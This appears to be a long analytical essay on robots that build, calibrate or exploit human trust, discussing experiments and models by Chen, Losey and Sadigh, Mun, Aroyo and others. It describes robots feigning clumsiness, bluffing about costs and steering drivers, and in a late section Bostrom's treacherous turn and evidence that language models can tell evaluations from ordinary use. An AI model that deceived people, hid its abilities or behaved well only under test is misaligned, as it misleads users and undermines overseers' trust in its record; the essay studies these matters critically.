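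The difficulty of the task also mattered. People who saw the robot succeed at a hard task trusted it with easier ones, but success at an easy task did much less for their trust in harder ones. With the car, people's trust in the task they had watched differed by 1.25 points from their trust in an easier task and by 2.43 points from their trust in a harder one. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household robot, although the two averages they print for it show the reverse and seem to have been swapped. Failure at an easy task seemed to lower trust in harder tasks more than failure at a hard task lowered trust in easier ones, but that result was weaker and could be chance.

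Among the household objects, people generally thought a bottle of soda was easy to pick up and a glass cup was harder. Moving from bottles to a wine glass therefore goes from easy to hard, the direction in which trust carries over poorly. This makes the trust-building strategy look more honest and less effective, because people seem to discount easy successes much as they should in the Bayesian example.

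Even so, in Chen and colleagues' tests, fewer people stopped the arm at the glass when it had started with the bottles. It is hard to say whether these people concluded too much from the bottles, because they usually saw the arm lift the can as well, and the can may have provided most of the real evidence. Suppose a capable robot lifts the can 97 per cent of the time and a clumsy one 60 per cent. Seeing the arm lift three bottles and a can would then raise its chance of success with the glass to about 72 per cent, which is not quite enough to justify letting it continue. If clumsy robots lifted fewer than about half of all cans, the same four successes would be enough.

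The experiment by Soh and colleagues was small. Each person saw only two demonstrations per robot and faced no consequences for wrong ratings. The researchers say trust also carried over in later experiments that used rewards and penalties and recorded when people took over from the robot.

They then built models in which trust varies from task to task. These predicted people's ratings for new tasks better than models with a single trust number, such as the trust-POMDP. One of them assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and apply what they learn to tasks that seem similar. A planner with such a model would predict little gain in trust from three bottles if the person saw bottles and glasses as different problems, so a harder test would earn it more reward. Maximizing reward would then lead it to provide better evidence, at least as far as people can judge which tasks are alike.

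### Truthful evidence chosen for its effect

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far one person can steer another using only true information. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance of guilt. The judge wants to be right and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can't lie about what an investigation finds, but he can choose what kind of investigation to run, and the judge knows which kind he chose.

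Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only those 30 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with such a result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts, and the prosecutor gets 60 convictions instead of 30.

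The judge knows all this and reasons perfectly, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent people, so she gets 70 cases in 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. So a person can be given true evidence, weigh it correctly, and change their decision because of it, while all of the benefit goes to whoever chose the evidence.

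Unlike the prosecutor, who gains from convicting the innocent, the wine-glass robot's trust-POMDP gets no reward when people trust an arm that then drops the glass. But the robot is less open than the prosecutor, because the judge knows how the investigation works and nobody tells the person at the table how the robot chose the bottles. Kamenica (2019) notes that this theory gives the sender of information more power to commit than other theories of communication do. The prosecutor fixes the investigation before anyone knows what it will find, whereas the robot's designers make no public commitment and already know how good the arm is when they set up the planner.

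A person who realised that the robot was choosing the tests could learn something from its choice. A capable robot trying to demonstrate its ability would reach for the goblet, since it would almost certainly succeed. If it chose a bottle instead, the person would have some reason to suspect that it was clumsy. But a person who thinks the robot is just clearing the table has no reason to ask why it left the goblet alone.

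### A signal with a published meaning

Peng and colleagues applied this theory to a self-driving car that nudges forward at a junction. Their rule shows how a signal can sometimes be misleading but still be honest overall. In their simulation, the human driver initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the car will go, and should drive cautiously if that estimate reaches 40 per cent. The driver's trust in the signal is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

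Under Peng and colleagues' formula, the car nudges every time it plans to go and about 22 per cent of the times it plans to stop, so about 53 per cent of nudges come from a car that is about to go. A driver with complete trust would raise their belief that the car will go from 20 per cent to 53. A driver with trust of 0.6 would raise it to exactly 40, which is just enough to make them cautious.

Anyone who took a nudge as a sure sign that the car would go would be wrong almost half the time. Peng and colleagues address this by assuming that people intuitively take a bigger nudge as a stronger sign that the car will go, and choosing the size at which this intuition agrees with the published rule. A driver who has never heard of the rule would then form the same belief as one who has studied it.

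This would be a good standard for the table too. A robot that met it would choose tests that people weigh correctly without help. Moving three bottles would not meet the standard if people took it as strong evidence about the glass. But Peng and colleagues modeled drivers' intuitions with a simple formula instead of measuring them, so it isn't known whether their own car would meet it.

The published rule also isn't the best one for the driver. In the simulation, a driver who gets no signal averages 0.2 points per crossing, and one who gets the signal described above averages 0.45. If the car nudged only when it was going to go, the driver would average 0.8. That simpler signal would prevent the same collisions, since the driver would be cautious whenever the car went. The extra nudges make drivers cautious in about 38 per cent of crossings instead of 20, and all of the added caution comes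 when the car was going to stop anyway. Peng and colleagues count this as a gain in safety, which it might be on a real road with other traffic, but in the model it prevents no additional collisions.

People who meet the same car every day could find this out by noticing how often it nudges without following through. Mun and colleagues describe a more general tension. Drivers take advantage of a car they can predict, for example by refusing to let it merge. Some planners avoid this by making the car unpredictable, but people then trust it less.

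### What counts as deception

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, by words or by actions. By this definition, the able robot does not deceive people when it lifts bottles to show that it can lift the glass, because it can. If an unreliable arm lifted bottles to make people think it could handle glasses, its designers would be deceiving people, even though it really did lift those bottles.

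Other definitions of deception differ on whether it must be intended and whether it must succeed. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, counts any action that misleads someone, even unintentionally, because he is interested in the effect on the person. He excludes failed attempts, which others include. So if the designers had honestly overestimated the arm's grip and the bottles misled people, this would be deception under Sætra's definition but not under the one used here.

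The philosopher John Danaher's definition covers any use of signals to create a false or misleading impression. According to *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, he divides deception by robots into three types:

- External state deception is about the world outside the robot, as when a robot says that a door is locked and it isn't.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as pain.
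- Hidden state deception conceals an ability or inner state that the robot does have.

When the arm deliberately drops a bottle it could have lifted, the robot hides an ability, so the drop belongs to the last type. It looks like an accident, so it misleads the person even though the robot says nothing false.

### Dropping bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues' planner dropped bottles on purpose in one simulation. The arm in that simulation would drop the wine glass nine times in ten, and lifting a bottle earned only 0.3 points.

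The robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person stops it, the planner infers that trust is already low, and the robot moves on to the glass, expecting the person to stop it again. If the person lets it take the can, the planner infers that trust is high, and the robot drops the bottles one after another. By the time it reaches for the glass, the person is likely to take over.

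The rewards make dropping the bottles worthwhile. If the person lets this arm try the glass, the team loses 7.8 points on average. Dropping all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so, ignoring discounting, it raises the team's expected score if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. With the usual 1 point per bottle, the team could give up as many as 3 points, and the person would have to become about 38 percentage points more likely to step in.

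Chen and colleagues never tested this policy on people. It relies on their assumption that people don't expect a robot to deceive them. Someone who suspected that the robot was dropping things deliberately would have no reason to trust it less with the glass, and might well become more confident in its grip while doubting its intentions.

There is a good case for the fumbling. The person starts out wrongly believing that the arm can handle a wine glass, which could get the glass broken, and ends up with a true belief. The arm can't speak, and Chen and colleagues point out that a human teammate would have told the other person what to expect. Nobody gets hurt, the bottles are sealed, and the person keeps their glass. The robot also acts in the person's interest, unlike the ones in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, which use trust to pursue aims that the person may not share.

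But the person reaches a true belief about the glass through a false belief about the bottles, and the false belief creates other problems. In the illustrative example, even a clumsy robot would drop three bottles in a row only about once in 8,000 tries, so a sensible person who saw this would probably conclude that the arm was broken. They might then stop it from doing anything, including the jobs it does well, and still be stopping it the next day. The simulation ends when the table is clear, so it leaves out any such problems.

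A robot could adjust a person's trust honestly. If it tried to lift the unbreakable goblet, and the goblet was as hard to lift as the glass, it would drop the goblet nine times in ten without pretending. A capable arm would lift it, so the same test would lower trust in a bad arm and raise trust in a good one, and the designers wouldn't have to decide beforehand which to do. They could also let the robot leave the glass for the person, or fit a light that comes on when the robot is likely to fail. The planner chose to fumble partly because it had none of these options.

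The damage could also last beyond the occasion. Sætra argues that even kind lies have a downside. If you always tell your partner that their outfit looks good, they may not mind, but they can no longer rely on your opinion of outfits. In the same way, someone who learns that a robot sometimes drops things on purpose can no longer learn much from a drop. The arm might be bad at handling that object, or the planner might have chosen the drop to make them more careful with the next one. Guo and colleagues' simulated robot, which gave distrustful people the opposite of its real advice, would make its own advice less informative in the same way.

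Sætra also worries about the effects on society. People who have been fooled by robots may become less trusting in general, including of each other. He offers an argument for this but no measurements. One robot's handling of a few plastic bottles seems unlikely to have so large an effect, but he is concerned with what happens when many machines fool many people.

### What people accept

A robot that can model what a person believes needs little more to deceive them. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) points out that a system can use such a model to explain itself or to tell white lies, and gives the example of a personal assistant that fibs to get its owner to eat well.

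Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked people what they thought of such behaviour. They recruited 147 people online and had them imagine a two-member team searching a building for victims after an earthquake. For 49 of them, both team members were human. Another 50 judged a robot's treatment of its human teammate, and the last 48 imagined that their own teammate was a robot. They rated how far they agreed that several kinds of behaviour were fine:

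- sending a false message that an area was clear, so that the teammate would search somewhere else
- explaining a route by saying that a door was blocked when it wasn't, because the real explanation was longer
- blocking the teammate's way so that they would have to unlock a door that the other needed to get through

Opinion on the false message was split, with few people in the middle, and it made little difference whether a human or a robot sent it. People were more willing to accept the white lie about the door, especially when it was told to a robot, in which case about 60 per cent approved. When Chakraborti and Kambhampati added that the teammate would probably find out, approval of the white lie and of the blocked path fell, except that approval of the white lie held up among people who were deceiving a robot.

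Another question, closer to the bottle example, was about an explanation of a route that was true but wasn't the reasoning that had produced the route. When a human gave the explanation to another human, only 15 per cent of respondents objected and more than half approved. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave it. People seem to mind truthful information chosen for its effect much less than false information. But this question was about explaining a plan, not about evidence of ability, where someone who is misled could lose a glass.

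The wording of the questions may also have raised approval. Each question about false information included the benefit to the team as a reason to agree, so people who doubted that benefit couldn't say so separately. The questions about blocking the path also mentioned "untrue information", although nobody had said anything untrue.

In the published version of *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) compare a machine that knows more than its user with a doctor who keeps bad news from a patient. Medical advice once recommended this, but they note that doctors and patients now support it much less. They say the main worry about lying for the greater good is whether the liar can be sure of the consequences. The fumbling arm's designers would need to be sure that the arm really was bad with glasses and that the person wouldn't give up on it altogether.

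*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, compared Danaher's three types of deception. Each of the 498 participants read one of three stories. In the first, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her husband, who is dead, will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records video. In the third, a robot working in a shop complains that lifting a sofa will leave it sore. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

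| Story | Type of deception | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead husband | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secret video | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Sore robot | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

The lie about the husband and the robot's complaint seemed about equally deceptive, but people approved of the lie on average and disapproved of the complaint. When Rosero and colleagues asked people how they would justify the lie, most of those who gave one of the common reasons said it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. Approval of the lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people must have objected to it.

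The fumbling arm hides an ability, which puts it in the same category as the secret camera, the least popular of the three stories. But it does so to prevent harm, like the care robot. The secret camera story is also a poor guide to how people feel about hidden abilities, because it also involves filming a guest without their knowledge. A robot that hid how well it could grip a bottle might bother people far less. I suspect the purpose matters more than the category, but the study had only one story per category, so it can't separate the two.

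Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. For the lie and the complaint, more than three quarters of people named nobody else. For the camera, 111 of 161 people named the owner or manager of the property, and 16 named whoever had made or programmed the robot. People named someone else when they could see who stood to gain from what the robot was hiding. With the fumbling arm, only the owner of the glass obviously gains.

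## Building trust when robot and person want different things

Chen and colleagues gave the fumbling arm and the person a single team reward, so even that arm gains nothing by working against the person. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh give each side its own reward. The robot knows the person's reward, but the person has to work out the robot's by watching it.

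### One plate instead of two

In their main example, a robot and a person set a table in two trips to the kitchen. On each trip, only one of them can carry plates, either one or two. At the end, each scores 1 point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Each also loses θ*n*² points for every trip on which they carried *n* plates, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

With those numbers, the robot and the person would each find it worthwhile to carry two plates a trip if the other wouldn't. Losey and Sadigh assume that when both know this, the robot carries all four plates. The robot then scores 4 − 1.6, or 2.4, while the person carries nothing and scores 4.

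If the person doesn't know the robot's costs, the robot can do better by bringing only one plate on the first trip. A second plate would have added 1 point and cost an extra 3θ, so a robot with nothing to hide would leave it behind only if its θ were above one third. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches two plates on the second trip. (Bringing no plates at all would be going too far. The person would still fetch two, but the robot would score only 2.)

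| | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's costs | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Person trusts the robot | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 4.8 |

The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table is a plate short.

Losey and Sadigh call a person trusting if that person assumes the robot acts as it would if they already knew its costs, and so never acts to influence them. This is closer to trust in the robot's aims than to trust in its ability. Their robot benefits from seeming less able or less willing than it is, whereas the wine-glass robot benefited from people thinking more highly of it.

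A more suspicious person, whom Losey and Sadigh call rational, would ask which robots have a reason to bluff. Carrying all four plates is worth 4 − 8θ to the robot and bluffing is worth 3 − θ, so the robot does better by bluffing whenever θ is above one seventh. A robot that carries a single plate could therefore either really find carrying hard, with θ between one third and 1, or be bluffing, with θ between one seventh and one third.

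The suspicious person's best choice depends on how common each kind of robot is. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5, about 78 per cent of the robots that bring one plate really find carrying hard. The person then fetches the other plates, just as a trusting person would, and loses the same 2 points. Losey and Sadigh also try a case in which most robots find carrying easy. There, only about 15 per cent of the robots that bring one plate would really find it hard, so the suspicious person stays put. The robot can't gain by bluffing, so it carries all four plates. A trusting person is still fooled, because they never consider that the robot might be bluffing.

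So besides knowing that a robot might mislead them, people need a fair idea of what robots like it usually can and will do. The designers know this, but the person dealing with the robot usually doesn't.

### Misleading actions that help both sides

The same kind of planning can leave the person better off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a person and a robot have ten seconds to push a table to a goal. Each tries to get it there while pushing as little as possible. The robot's penalty for pushing is about five times the person's, but the person starts out believing that the robot's penalty is almost zero.

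A robot that plans around the person's trust first pulls the table the wrong way. The person concludes that the robot has little interest in reaching the goal and takes over the pushing. The table ends up closer to the goal than with a robot that simply pushes, and the robot and the person each have a lower total penalty for effort and distance from the goal.

Here the person began with a false belief that was hurting both sides. The robot's pull was misleading, since the robot did want the table at the goal, but the pull moved the person's estimate of the robot's effort in the right direction. In the plate example with mostly capable robots, the person's first guess was roughly right and the bluff made it less accurate. The benefit also depended on the person learning from what the robot did. When the simulated person ignored the robot's actions, the robot wasted its effort, and the simpler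 robots sometimes did better.

Losey and Sadigh then tried a misleading robot on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to keep a simulated pole upright on a moving cart. The robot could also push the cart. In five trials it helped throughout, and in another five it began by tipping the pole off balance. When the robot tipped the pole, people spent more time working the controls, but the pole stayed up for less time.

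The volunteers also changed their minds about the robot's goal. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that it wanted the pole upright and shared their objective averaged 5.60 with the helpful robot and 3.45 with the tipping one. But they felt about equally sure in both cases that they understood what it wanted (5.45 and 5.05, *p* = 0.38), so most of them seem to have been misled without noticing.

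They were partly right, though. The robot did have an objective that they lacked, because its reward counted how much the person took part as well as whether the pole stayed up. Losey and Sadigh programmed the tipping by hand, following the general idea of their model, so the test shows how people react to such a robot but not that a planner would produce the same behavior.

They suggest using robots like this in rehabilitation. Someone recovering from a stroke can let an exercise robot move their arm for them, which defeats the purpose of the exercise. A robot that seems to lose interest might get them to do more of the work, which would benefit them, whereas the person who fetches extra plates for a bluffing robot gets nothing in return.

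### Why self-driving cars try to influence drivers

Drivers and self-driving cars often want the same gap in traffic. Mun and colleagues, who built the BAIT planner, think a self-driving car needs some influence over other drivers, because drivers stop letting in a car that always gives way, which makes each merge harder than the last.

BAIT estimates how strongly a driver believes that the car will give way. This belief, φ, runs from 0 (the driver is sure the car will push in) to 1 (the driver is sure it will yield). The planner also calculates the driver's uncertainty, *H*, which is 1 when φ is one half and 0 at either end. It then adds up two penalties, and the designers decide how much weight each one gets:

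influence penalty = 0.8(1 − *H*)² + 0.2φ²

trust penalty = 0.9*H*² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

| What the driver believes | Influence penalty | Trust penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly give way | 1.00 | 0 |
| It could go either way | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly push in | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A car that optimises only for influence tries to be hard for drivers to predict, while one that optimises only for trust tries to be predictable. The mixed version optimises for influence if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges worked or if the driver seems to expect it to yield, and for trust otherwise. In every version, the planner effectively rules out any manoeuvre whose estimated penalty, which includes the risk of a collision, is too high.

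The trust penalty really measures predictability. Unlike the trust-POMDP, BAIT has no number for how much the driver trusts the car, so Mun and colleagues had to ask people afterwards. They had 30 participants drive a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, while the self-driving car merged in front of them 20 times with each version. These are the median ratings from 1 to 7:

| | Trust only | Mixed | Influence only |
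|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable driving beside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The mixed version held drivers back about as well as the influence-only one (*p* = 0.811), and both did so more than the trust-only version. Mun and colleagues present the mixed version as a way to keep influence while preserving trust. People trusted it significantly more than the influence-only version, but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. The trust-only car had a median of 5, but drivers increasingly refused to let it in.

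It is less certain that drivers yield because the car is unpredictable. In a separate simulation, an openly pushy car held drivers back no better than an openly polite one, and Mun and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than whether a car seems pushy. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive when they had been sure for a while, so a predictable car was bound to do badly.

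### How influence lasts

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, measured how quickly people stop responding to a car programmed to influence them. The team includes Losey and several of the people behind BAIT. They started with a common type of planner that assumes a driver will always respond to the same move in the same way. The planner was rewarded when the person slowed down, while the person earned points for making progress along the road.

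Each participant met the car 36 times, on highways, at intersections and at roundabouts. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and another ten drove in a simulator. By the end, the online participants were passing the car more often, and the drivers were getting further along the road. The drivers had practised alone until they scored like experts, so the change probably came from learning about the car.

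Sagheb and colleagues then built planners that expect people to adapt. One planner flew a drone across a room while a person walked back and forth to fetch blocks, so their paths kept crossing. The planner added a bonus for keeping the person unsure what the drone was trying to achieve, so the drone switched at random between backing off early and holding its course until the person was close. Eleven people crossed paths with it 25 times, and it spent less time backing away than a drone that always gave way at the same distance.

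A fuller version of the planner controlled a simulated car in a test with 20 drivers. After 30 meetings in each of two settings, it still got drivers to slow down or yield, while two simpler planners had lost much of their effect. One of the simpler planners added random noise to the car's movements, so erratic movement alone was not enough to keep the effect. The drivers found the fuller planner the hardest of the three to predict.

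The capable robot with the wine glass doesn't need to hide anything, because someone who knew its grip, its reward and its whole plan would still do well to let it take the glass. But a driver who learned that a car earned points for slowing them down would have good reason to stop yielding to it. When a robot's aims conflict with a person's, the robot can therefore lose reward if the person understands those aims and calibrates their trust accordingly, and a good enough planner will try to prevent that.

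Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if it earns more reward than the robot's starting policy and changes the person's behavior. This definition leaves out the person's interests, so the able arm and the one that ruins the glass in the dishwasher can both be influential.

### Why a driver is not a teammate

The person at the table wants the glass cleared, so they gain when the arm succeeds, and they can stop it at no risk to themselves. A driver in the next lane gains nothing when the car merges in front of them, and resisting could cause a crash. In the reward that Sagheb and colleagues gave their car, the two sides shared only the aim of avoiding a collision, and the car lost 10 points for one while the person lost 100.

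The driver also didn't choose to work with the car, and may not even know that a computer is driving it. Someone who buys a robot arm can return it if they dislike how it behaves, but the driver doesn't have that option with a car that belongs to someone else.

Drivers, by contrast, don't expect much help from each other. They edge forward, hold their speed to close a gap and try to look more determined than they are. A driver who yields to a pushy car loses a few seconds but isn't betrayed, because they never relied on it to look after their interests. Betraying a teammate seems worse than outmanoeuvring a stranger, even if the stranger loses more time.

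Mun and colleagues say that drivers who refuse to let a cautious car in are exploiting it. That describes someone who speeds up just to block a merge, but a car changing lanes normally has to wait for a gap, so a driver who keeps a steady speed isn't exploiting it. The car has to influence the driver if it is to merge promptly. Whether this is also good for traffic depends on the people behind the car, who may be stuck if it waits, and the experiments with one car and one driver don't measure that.

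### What good behaviour reveals about aims

The dishwasher robot is a harder case than the pushy car because the person believes it shares their goals. Its reward agrees with the person's wishes about the bottles, so it will clear them exactly as a helpful robot would. It has no reason to act differently until it reaches the glass.

A robot that looks ahead may also have a strategic reason to behave well. In *A Theory of Credibility*, a work of economic theory, Sobel (1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show reliability only through actions, such as providing accurate information or useful services. The partner therefore has a reason to build a good reputation, and sometimes a reason to take advantage of it later.

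Suppose a person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a robot is friendly, and that friendly robots always behave well. An unfriendly robot might wait for a big prize and behave perfectly until then, or it might be careless and slip up in 30 per cent of rounds. In the careless case, the chance that a robot is friendly after five good rounds is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7⁵) ≈ 0.96

If unfriendly robots wait, 0.7 becomes 1 and the answer is 0.8, the same as at the start.

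| Good rounds seen | Unfriendly robots wait | Unfriendly robots slip in 30% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |

This matters most when the stakes go up. If handing over a precious glass gains the person 3 points when the robot is friendly and loses 27 when it isn't, they should do it only if the robot is more than 90 per cent likely to be friendly. After five good rounds, someone who assumes that unfriendly robots are careless will expect to gain about 1.8 points by handing it over. If unfriendly robots actually wait for the stakes to rise, the same decision loses 3 points on average.

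The unbreakable goblet is a good test of ability because a clumsy arm will often drop it, even if the robot would gain a lot by holding on. An unfriendly robot can choose to pass a test of its aims, so such a test works only if the robot can't tell it from a real high-stakes task, or if misbehaving during the test would gain the robot enough to tempt it. Inspecting the robot's reward may be easier. The designers of a planner like the trust-POMDP can read the reward directly, but the person at the table has to rely on what the designers say.

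The order of the jobs matters too. Suppose an unfriendly arm would gain 3 points by ruining the glass, after which the person would never let it touch anything again, and each of the other four objects on the table is worth 1 point to it. If the glass comes first, ruining it would gain the arm 3 points but lose it 4, so the arm leaves the glass intact. If the glass comes last, the arm gains the 3 points and loses nothing. Leaving the glass until the end is the best order for building trust in an able and friendly arm, but it also gives an unfriendly arm the most to gain from ruining the glass.

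Starting small still has advantages. It limits what an unfriendly partner can take early on and exposes any partner who can't resist a small prize. Even a partner who is only waiting for a bigger prize does useful work until then. Sobel argues that reputation can justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. A household robot with years of work ahead of it has more to lose than one hired for a single evening. But the prospect of losing future work protects people only while that work is worth more to the robot than the biggest prize within reach.

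Most household robots today don't plan how to build their reputations, so the strategic partner in these examples is more likely to be a company that sells a helpful device and later uses it to sell something else. A robot's good record can also go out of date. In the doctoral thesis *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, Aroyo warns that criminals could take over a robot through the internet and use the trust that people already have in it. The robot could still grip objects as well as before while serving the criminals.

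### The treasure hunt experiment

Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, tested whether a robot could earn people's trust by being useful and then use that trust to influence them. They borrowed the method from social engineering, in which con artists win people's confidence to get information or money from them. iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child, asked people private questions, helped them in a treasure hunt and then urged them to gamble their winnings.

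*Expectations Vs. Reality* (Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues, 2021) describes the game in more detail and repeats it with a faulty robot. In the original game, each of 61 participants had 20 minutes to find five eggs hidden in a room, for a prize of €7.50. Nobody told them what iCub was there for. It chatted with them for a few minutes, and soon after the game began it explained that they could touch its torso for a hint. It then pointed towards an egg or gave a spoken clue, and its hints were always reliable.

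When someone found all five eggs in time, iCub announced without warning that there was a sixth. They could keep their €7.50, or look for the last egg and either double their money or lose it all. Everyone who had found the five eggs took the gamble.

In the follow-up, iCub's voice became distorted, its arm jerked as it pointed, one of its clues came out as noise, and towards the end it collapsed and restarted. It explained each fault afterwards to half of the participants. Aroyo and colleagues analysed results from 63 people. Only 15 found all five eggs. All 15 gambled, and seven won.

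Those results suggest that a robot can fail badly and still get people to go along with it. But the faults did not make its advice worse, since the garbled clue also appeared correctly on a screen. Only 22 of the 63 people noticed all four faults. The faults may also have had some effect. People found fewer eggs than in the original game, and they went back for another hint less often after failing to find an egg where iCub had sent them. Aroyo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the faults did not significantly affect trust.

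It is also hard to tell how much iCub's earlier help contributed to people's decisions to gamble. In both experiments, iCub made the offer only to people who had just won with its hints available. People who have just found five eggs might be happy to look for a sixth whoever suggests it. Isolating the effect of trust would require some winners to get the same offer from a stranger, a printed card or a robot that had not helped.

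The gamble also cost people little on average. The 15 who took it in the follow-up went home with an average of €7, only 50 cents less than if they had all refused. iCub gained nothing if they lost. So the experiments show that people will take a risk at the suggestion of a robot that has been helpful, but not how they would respond if the robot or its owner stood to profit from their losses.

### The treacherous turn

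In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar danger with advanced AI, which he calls the treacherous turn. While an AI system is weak, people can shut it down or change it if they dislike what it does, so it has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, that reason disappears, and a system with different goals from people's could turn on them without warning.

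In the treacherous turn, the system's power to resist has the same role as the valuable prize in the table example. A long record of good behaviour while people are still in control is therefore compatible with both friendly and unfriendly aims. A cleverer system might even have a better record, because it would be better at working out what its testers wanted to see.

Bostrom's argument depends on a system having lasting aims of its own and being able to tell when it is safe to act on them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) studied a related ability, telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model they tried did this far better than chance, though not as well as people. If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence that it has no hidden aims, though this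 ability doesn't prove that it has them.

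## Whether benefit, consent or disclosure makes it legitimate

Nobody can defend the dishwasher robot by pointing to what the person gains from it. The designers of the able robot can, and their best argument has five premises:

1. The robot and the person have the same goal, which is to clear the table without breaking anything.
2. The arm can lift the glass, and its designers know that it can.
3. The person's distrust is a mistake, and it costs the team points.
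4. The robot raises the person's trust by doing its job well in front of them.
5. Influence that meets these conditions is legitimate.

The last line of this list is a moral claim, so someone could reject it and still accept all the factual claims. The factual claims also need checking, because designers make them about people they have never met. For example, a friendly robot with the wrong numbers in its reward function would not share the person's goal, even if nobody meant any harm.

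### If the designers overrate the arm

Suppose the designers believe that the arm lifts 95 per cent of wine glasses, but it lifts only 60 per cent. They would calculate that letting it try is worth 2.4 points on average. The true value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−9), or −1.8 points, while intervening is worth 0. In this case, fewer interventions mean more broken glasses and a lower score.

In the earlier example, a rise in confidence from 60 to 90 per cent raised the chance that a person stays put at the glass from 0.14 to 0.86. Multiplying those chances by the real value of letting the arm try gives the team's average score for the glass:

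| Glasses the arm really lifts | Value of letting it try | Average before trust-building | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 0.43 | 2.57 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 0.34 | 2.06 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −1.8 | −0.26 | −1.54 |
| 30% | −5.4 | −0.77 | −4.63 |

Trust-building makes the team about six times as exposed to the arm's real ability, whether that ability is good or bad.

The planner would not detect the error, because it treats the robot's ability as fixed. When someone stops the arm, the planner revises its estimate of their trust but not its estimate of the grip. So if a person reaches for the glass because they can see that it is wet, the planner attributes this to too little trust in the robot. Chen and colleagues list the assumption of fixed ability as a limitation, since real abilities change over time, and say the model could be extended to track ability as well.

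The designers can reply that they don't need certainty, because if they think the arm is equally likely to lift 60 per cent of glasses or all of them, trust-building raises the average score from about 0.09 to 0.51. But the people who got the bad arm lose out while those who got the good one gain, and many of the people who lost out would have stopped the robot if it had gone straight for the glass.

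### Reasons for carrying your own glass

People sometimes stop a robot for reasons other than distrust. The glass may have been a wedding present that someone likes to handle themselves. If carrying it themselves is worth 4 points to them, they should step in even if the robot arm never fails, because the robot's success is worth only 3. The trust-POMDP can't represent this preference because it assigns every intervention 0 points, so it treats theirs as a sign of low trust.

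Seeing the robot handle three more bottles will not make them care less about the glass, so the strategy may do them no harm. But stopping a robot that has just done everything right can feel rude, so some people may let it continue against their own wishes.

A mistaken belief can also be reasonable. A newcomer who has never seen the arm work has little reason to think it will lift the glass more than three times in four, so stopping it is sensible. They are wrong about this arm because they lack a fact that its designers have, and the obvious remedy is to tell them.

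### Earning trust by doing the job

The defence is strongest on how the robot raises trust, because robots can get people to cooperate by doing much less. In Booth, Tompkin and colleagues' *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), a robot waited outside two Harvard dormitories and asked people to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let anyone follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning about thieves who got in this way.

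Of 16 people who arrived alone, only 3 let the plain robot in. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 did. Groups were also more likely than people on their own to let the plain robot in, with 10 of 14 doing so. Of the 15 individuals and groups who said the robot might be a bomb, 13 helped it anyway.

The cookies were no evidence that the robot was safe. A robot that lifts bottles to show that it can lift things behaves very well by comparison. But this defence requires that lifting bottles be evidence that the robot can handle the glass, and a clumsy arm could lift three bottles almost as reliably as a capable one. If people become more confident than the bottles warrant, the robot's actual performance explains only part of their trust.

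### Steering people for their own good

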